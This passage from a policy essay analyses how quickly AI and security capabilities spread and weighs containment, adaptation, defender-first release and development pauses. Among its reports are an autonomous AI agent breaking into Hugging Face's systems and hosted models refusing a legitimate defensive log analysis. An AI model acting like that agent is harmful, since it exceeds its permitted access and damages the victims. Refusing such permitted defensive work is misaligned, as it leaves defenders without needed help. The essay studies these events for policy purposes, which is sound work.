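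The second theory is that weapons have become much harder to copy. An imitator has an advantage only if it can easily acquire the industry it needs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each may interfere with others. Before the First World War, Germany quickly caught up with Britain's new battleships despite significant obstacles. China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter even with the help of foreign investment, trade and extensive cyber-espionage.

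On this account, stolen blueprints are not enough because much of the knowledge is tacit and divided among many people. Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that China had invested more than $20 billion in aircraft engines over a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

Complex software is also hard to build. The F-35 fighter runs on 5.6 million lines of code. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis describe 5.9 defects per thousand lines as a relatively low error rate, which would mean about 33,000 defects in the F-35. Anyone who rewrote that code would have to find and fix their own defects, but a thief who copies it also gets the original programmers' corrections. The stolen program is already finished, while someone who steals a drawing of a turbine still has to build it. Complexity therefore protects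 software only from people who have to rebuild it, or who lack the equipment it needs or controls. For example, nobody fully understands the hundreds of billions of weights in a large language model, but a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Several Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading AI developers. The second theory would predict long lags, because rebuilding a leading model takes tacit skill, large teams and a lot of money. One likely reason they have kept up is that they can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing, whereas a country copying a jet engine has no equivalent shortcut. They can also find out fairly quickly whether an experiment has worked. Gilli and Gilli quote an opposing view from Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who thought rivals could imitate software quickly because it takes little capital or industry. That reason no longer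 applies to the best AI models, but their prediction of quick imitation has been more accurate than the Gillis' theory.

### When publication helps attackers more

Fast spread is less worrying if it helps defenders as much as attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. It argues that publication mainly helps attackers who can use the knowledge but would not have found it otherwise.

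How many more attackers gain a capability depends on what the researchers publish. Suppose that of 1,000 would-be attackers, five could discover a technique themselves, 50 could build a tool from a paper about it, and 600 could run a finished tool. Publishing the paper then equips 45 new attackers, and publishing the tool equips another 550. With AI models, the paper mostly helps highly skilled groups, the code helps less skilled ones, and the weights help people who can't afford to train the model themselves.

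Disclosure helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can put it in place cheaply. The maker of flawed software can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Defence is harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. The design of a uranium centrifuge does not help people protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

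Many misuses of AI are harder to fix than a software flaw because they exploit ordinary social habits, such as recognising people by voice on the phone. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that using it could mean monitoring people's calls and raising false alarms about genuine ones. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. Deepfakes support this conclusion, since victims still have no technical defence. GPT-2 supports it less, because OpenAI found little misuse even after a full copy of the model was public.

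The contrast with computer security looks weaker than it did in 2020. Most WannaCry victims could have installed a free patch two months before the attack, and in Epoch AI's tests, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. AI lets less skilled attackers use published knowledge, which increases the number who benefit from publication, but it also lets more attackers find flaws on their own, which reduces that number. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it is unclear whether publishing a flaw now helps attackers more or less than it used to.

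### Are the lags shrinking?

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a discussion held after GPT-3 appeared. Participants suggested that developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. This was about right for the best-equipped rivals, since DeepMind finished Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. It was far too short for open models, which took 23 months to match GPT-3 on a generous reading. That lag shrank between 2022 and January 2025, as open models took 16 months to match GPT-4 and four to come close to o1.

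Since then, the estimates have disagreed even about the direction.

| Estimate | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3 months (average, January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Lowest point around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months (2026) |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 2 to 3.5 months (June 2026) |
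| AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

Epoch AI's two estimates barely differ, and the average gap in scores was about seven points in the first study and eight in the second.

The second and third rows contradict each other more seriously. *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks and finds the gap has grown since DeepSeek-R1, while yaroslavvb finds it has shrunk since DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek released the two models less than a month apart, so the choice of starting point explains much of the disagreement.

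The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at only four to six months on public benchmarks. Its figure for private benchmarks may be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse.

These estimates suggest that the lag has varied between about two and ten months since early 2025, with no clear trend. That may change, since Interconnects predicts that the closed American labs will pull clearly ahead, even though it describes recent open-weight models as very capable.

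In most of the other cases, the lag did not shrink steadily either. Among the deepfake tools, the time from first demonstration to open release was longer for voice cloning than for face swapping, shorter for image generators, and longer again for video. Criminals took up exposed government exploits within weeks in both 2010 and 2017, so that lag had little room to shrink. The clearest decline is in Mandiant's average time from a patch to the first known attack, though part of it comes from attackers' growing preference for zero-days.

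### How much 19 cases can show

The table's 19 rows are too few to cover the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no explanations. The rows aren't independent, since two come from Stuxnet, two come from a single leak, and OpenAI gave the first demonstration in five of the AI cases. Several explanations also tend to apply at once. Face swapping needed little equipment, came with public code and met strong demand, so we can't tell from that case which mattered most.

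Many of the cases in the table became well known because they spread, so the table can't be used to estimate the odds that the next capability will spread within a year. The cases can still disprove a general rule. The reasoning models show that a capability can spread quickly without a published method, and industrial sabotage shows that knowing something is possible does not guarantee quick imitation.

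A few missing cases could change the averages substantially. Ten rows have a usable figure for the lag from first demonstration to open release, and their median is just over five months. Adding five missing capabilities that were demonstrated but never released would raise the median to 12 months, and adding ten would raise it to 15 years or more.

The table also omits failed attempts, because the replication column lists only the first group known to have succeeded. For example, it doesn't include EleutherAI's attempt to match GPT-3, which fell well short. The column therefore gives some indication of how soon the first group will catch up with a developer, but not of how soon a particular rival will.

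Secret cases could make the lags longer or shorter. If the NSA already knew about differential cryptanalysis when IBM found it, the first replication had happened by 1974, and the 16-year lag in the table is far too long. The flaws that RAND studied would lengthen the lags, because almost 40 percent were still secret at the time of the study and would not have appeared in a public list of cases.

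## What the lags mean for strategies that keep a capability in few hands

A developer whose new model could help people cause serious harm has to decide who may use it before anyone knows how quickly others will catch up. If recent lags are a guide, keeping such a model closed will delay an open-weight equivalent by months. The lag for hacking capabilities was four to seven months in July 2026. Researchers disagree about how useful a delay of that length is and whether governments should try to extend it.

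### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Containment is most attractive where a single successful attack would be a disaster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends it on those grounds. Its authors worry about terrorists and small hostile states, which are less predictable than major powers and so harder to deter. An engineered virus would multiply while doctors were still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies often run software that has gone unpatched for years, because the plant can't stop, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. Hackers could switch smart thermostats on and off every few minutes to cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

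Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. Where it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, they want controls on chips, weights and use. Governments would license and track advanced chips, some of which would shut down if they left their permitted country. Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and states would agree not to allow the release of models as capable as an expert virologist. Hosted models would refuse dangerous requests, except from scientists who prove who they are. The plan does not try to protect weights from a superpower's spies, because that could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

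Toner replies that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Within a couple of years, a gaming laptop can often do what once took a world-class computing cluster. Chip controls can limit who builds the most advanced models, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Enforcement would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

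Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent the spread indefinitely. But they also write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, which is close to Toner's position. The two sides disagree mostly about how far governments should go to gain that time.

The agreement on releasing weights matters most to this plan. A terrorist group that can download a model doesn't need to train one or get past the safeguards on a hosted one. The student copies of GPT-2 showed that the developer least worried about a release determines when it happens. An agreement without China would achieve little, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and its rivals did on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.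 Cooperation is more plausible on models that help design biological viruses than on models that hack, since both governments want good hacking tools.

### What a restriction costs legitimate users

Every restriction also stops some harmless work. A company that runs a language model can't easily tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer measures that act later, when more of the facts are known, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit. Their shorter piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives three conditions that favour restricting access anyway: the possible harm is very large, later measures would not be enough, and the restriction can be narrow.

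Their test multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the share of misuse that the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use that it prevents. A result above one means the restriction does more good than harm.

Suppose people use a model legitimately 1,000 times for every misuse, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. The ratio of total harm to total benefit is then 0.5. If closing the model to all but a few customers prevents 90 percent of misuse and 60 percent of legitimate use, the ratio of those two percentages is 1.5. The product of the two ratios is 0.75, which is below 1, so the restriction is not worth it. For identity checks that prevent 80 percent of misuse and only 2 percent of legitimate use, the product would be 20.

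If each misuse did 5,000 times as much harm, even closing the model would pass easily, with a score of 7.5. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm from a rare catastrophe, so people who assume different worst cases can get opposite answers from the same test.

A short lag doesn't change the score, because misuse and legitimate use both resume when an open-weight equivalent appears. But a six-month delay only postpones the harm unless somebody uses that time to prepare.

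### Why the leaders meet the danger first

The leading developers are usually in the best position to use the time before a capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues reach this conclusion from the falling cost of training. Suppose a model that can carry out a new kind of attack costs $1 billion to train today, and the price falls tenfold every two years. (The company Mosaic claimed that the cost of matching GPT-3's performance fell that much within two years.) A developer that can spend $1 billion has the capability now, one with $100 million gets it in two years, and one with $10 million gets it in four. By then, the first developer's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $100 billion to train today.

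The richest developers tend to discover new dangers first, and they still have better models when others reach the level at which those dangers appeared. They can warn governments and use their models to find and repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Anthropic took this approach when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Pilz and colleagues describe several ways the advantage can fail. A developer may not notice a dangerous ability until after releasing the model. In some fields, extra performance eventually stops being useful, so followers catch up with the leader. The leader can still run more copies of its model, but that may not be enough in fields that favour attackers. For example, an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a poison that a slightly worse model designed.

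Defenders also need permission to use a strong model. Protecting a power company may require giving the model access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation may require letting it read their private messages. Toner accepts that the best models can help defend against weaker ones, but treats this as only one part of preparing.

### What people can do with the delay

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. Developers can keep their best models closed for a while, which delays its end, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, which starts it sooner. Toner thinks the buffer for one biological danger began when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That warning did not depend on an attack, or even on a model that could clearly give such help.

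*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. People can make the harmful use harder, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage when it succeeds. To protect against attacks on a power grid, governments could agree to prosecute one another's hackers, grid companies could use AI to find and patch their flaws, and hospitals could install backup generators, which work equally well whether the attackers used an open-weight model, a stolen one or none.

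Sometimes the materials needed to use a capability are easier to control than the software. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it looked for poisons instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the program had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules on a 2015 laptop. The researchers had built it from public data and software, so restricting one copy would not have kept others from making their own. But a poisoner still has to make the molecule, and Anderljung and Hazell think checks on chemical orders probably matter more than limits on the program.

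Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, which they expect to weaken as more organisations become able to train advanced models. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3 required. They also recommend that developers release their best models in stages, to give everyone else longer to prepare.

The main objection is that adaptation is slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. Software moves faster, but as WannaCry showed, many organisations leave even free patches uninstalled. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several new dangers arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but it won't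 be enough to replace a power grid's control systems, so projects of that kind have to begin when the danger is only forecast.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get an adequate substitute. Commey notes that some attackers have several ways to get one. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through a reseller or wait for a foreign release. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to do any of these.

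On Commey's illustrative values, a well-equipped attacker has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute for the model within a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50 percent chance. After a year, releasing the model at the start would therefore make a difference to the 39 in every 100 such attackers and 50 in every 100 defenders who would not have found a substitute. If both groups find the model equally useful, defenders gain more from release. Attackers gain more if defenders are the quicker group to find substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, defenders are much quicker, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

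These figures leave out opportunists, who would misuse a free tool but would never look for a substitute. The classmates who use nudify apps are an example. Releasing a tool gives nearly all of these people an ability they would otherwise lack.

Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The share of combinations in which controlled access was best fell from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as skilled attackers found substitutes faster, and rose from 2.5 to 38.2 percent as opportunistic misuse became more harmful. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. But they suggest that a debate about spies and terrorists can overlook much of a restriction's effect, which is to limit opportunistic misuse.

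A breach at Hugging Face shows how restrictions can delay a defender. According to Commey, the company disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff first sent records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to leading models for analysis, using commercial services. The models refused the requests because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on the company's own machines. This also kept the sensitive records away from outside model providers.

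The incident is better evidence about safeguards than about withholding access, since Hugging Face could use the closed models but they refused the work. Hugging Face didn't name those models, and nobody has published how often such refusals happen or run the same analysis with different models. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped, and a hospital in the same position might have had no other model to use.

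Publishing more models would not necessarily have prevented the break-in either. OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver was one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model of their own ready. Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has already checked.

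### Can defenders finish in time?

A defender-first release helps only if the selected defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do. In it, *m* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* is the rate at which adversaries acquire a substitute, and *T* is the number of years until public release. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of half a year. The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that the two waits are independent.

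After *t* years, the chance that defenders are still working is e^(−*mt*), and the chance that adversaries are still looking is e^(−*st*). The chance that defenders finish in the next brief moment d*t*, with adversaries still empty-handed, is therefore *m* × e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*) × d*t*. Adding up these moments from the start to the public release gives

*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*T*)).

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries given unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the public release.

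Suppose defenders need half a year on average, so *m* is 2, and the public release comes after half a year. With Commey's illustrative value for adversaries, *s* = 0.95, the first part is 2/2.95, or 0.678, and the second is 0.771. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 52 percent. If adversaries need only 5.5 months on average, the middle of the range for open-weight hacking models in July 2026, *s* is 2.18 and the chance falls to about 42 percent.

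| Chance that defenders finish first | Adversaries need 12.6 months on average | Adversaries need 5.5 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders need 6 months, release after 6 | 52% | 42% |
| Defenders need 6 months, release after 12 | 64% | 47% |
| Defenders need 3 months, release after 6 | 74% | 62% |

Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than doubling their head start, especially against fast adversaries. If adversaries find a substitute in 5.5 months on average, a longer wait before public release mostly delays people who are not adversaries.

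The lag between model releases is only a proxy for *s*, as Commey warns. An adversary who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open release, and one who lacks chips or trained staff may still be unable to use the model months after its release.

The assumption of a constant rate also affects the result, because it gives adversaries a real chance of success in the first few weeks. An adversary who is waiting for an open-weight release has no chance until the release comes. If adversaries always got their substitute after exactly 5.5 months, defenders who took six months on average would finish first about 60 percent of the time instead of 42 percent.

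The formula also treats deployment as a single event, but some organisations install a repair the same day and others never do. A 42 percent chance of success for a typical defender can still leave the most vulnerable ones exposed.

### How long could the leaders pause?

Some people want to slow the leading developers themselves, mainly for fear of losing control of more advanced AI. If only the leader stops, the pause can last until the nearest follower draws level. How long that takes depends on how much the follower has been borrowing from the leader. In Gan's simplest model, in which the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, the catch-up times are:

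| Share of the follower's progress borrowed from the leader | Leader four months ahead | Leader six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 8.3 months |
| Four-fifths | 8 months | 12 months |

The follower's growing stock of chips shortens these times, and lags between released models are only a rough guide to the gap between labs.

In Gan's main scenario, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it uses at least 0.86 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At 0.5 percent, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower's own research moves at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. Against a stronger rival, the leader would have to keep more of its research going to stay ahead.

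A pause by both countries could last longer, but each could gain by secretly continuing. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points if both keep to the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1 if inspectors catch it and the race restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5).

Inspectors have to detect the follower breaking the agreement before it closes the gap, and they have less time to do so each month because the follower keeps adding chips. Inspections must therefore become more intensive, and after 18.9 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement isn't worth the cost even at the start.

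Gan invented the payoffs, so these dates illustrate how an agreement could expire but don't predict when. Even when inspections are just good enough to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time.

The benefit of a pause is also very uncertain. In Gan's scenario, racing at full speed carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A two-year joint pause cuts this to 7 percent if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can then end the danger from the other's program, but only to 79 percent if it can't.

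A pause does little to contain capabilities that already exist. Pilz and colleagues point out that during a pause, more and more people would still become able to build models as dangerous as those that prompted it. If the leaders stop while followers continue, the leaders also lose some of the advantage they would need for defence. A pause is therefore better suited to addressing what future models might do than to limiting who will soon have today's models.

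### Resilience without emergency powers

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would put most of the effort into making society harder to damage. They object most to what they call extraordinary interventions. These are imposed before there is clear evidence of harm, burden the makers of a tool instead of the people who misuse it, and bypass the normal lawmaking process. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

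Opponents of restricting access point to the history of computer security. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could shut down major shopping sites. Companies and governments responded with rewards for people who reported flaws, safer browsers and better patching, without restricting access to computers. For years, automated programs that anyone can download have been better than people at finding flaws. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

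Restrictions also tend to grow. If open-weight models are only months behind, a government that seriously wants to contain a capability has to control open releases, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of containment to say where they would stop. They also think containment is brittle, because one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

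Older security tools are an imperfect comparison because they mostly found flaws, and turning a flaw into a working attack usually took a skilled person. GLM 5.3 did both against Firefox, so many more people can now use the same technology to attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs money and cooperation from many parts of government, and that the United States has been bad at providing either. They think this is a reason to fix ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to doubt that schools, hospitals and power companies will be ready in time. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to permanent controls and to treating a delay as a defence.

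### Where the positions divide

Much of the disagreement is about how fast defences deploy, which varies greatly between defenders. If defenders have a six-month head start and adversaries need 5.5 months on average, Commey's formula gives a browser maker that needs one month an 85 percent chance of success, and a power company that needs two years a 14 percent chance. Nobody has published good figures for how long AI-assisted repairs take to reach most users, but the companies that used Mythos Preview could collect them.

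Whether defence can keep pace with attack also matters. In hacking it often can, if the NCSC is right that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. But victims of sexual deepfakes still have to rely on laws and on the companies that host the tools. Where no defence is coming, Toner's buffer achieves little, and the choice is to restrict the capability for as long as possible or live with the harm. Pilz and colleagues think governments should identify such capabilities early and prepare to limit them.

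People also differ on whether a single early misuse could be catastrophic. A late defence still prevents most of the harm if that harm comes from many small crimes. But if one engineered virus could kill millions, the defence has to work before the first attempt, and even a restriction with serious drawbacks may be worthwhile. None of the tools in the cases of software spreading since 1970 gave a small group the means to kill on that scale, so these cases can't settle the disagreement or justify confidence about a model that does.

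How much these strategies restrict liberty depends on what governments have to monitor. Rules for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips affect a few companies, but rules for a capability that runs on a gaming PC would affect millions of people, and the state would need extraordinary powers to enforce them.

Restrictions also concentrate power in the companies that hold the capability. Commey notes that a developer earns subscription revenue from a closed model whether or not closing it makes anyone safer, so its preference for restriction is poor evidence that restriction is needed. A company's preference for openness is also poor evidence, because the company gains users while other people are harmed by misuse.

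A clear end point for the restriction would reduce both drawbacks. Commey suggests tying a defender-first release to results such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing it whenever a comparable foreign model appears. Developers would then have to show what defenders had done with the time, and could not extend a restriction just because the schedule allowed it.
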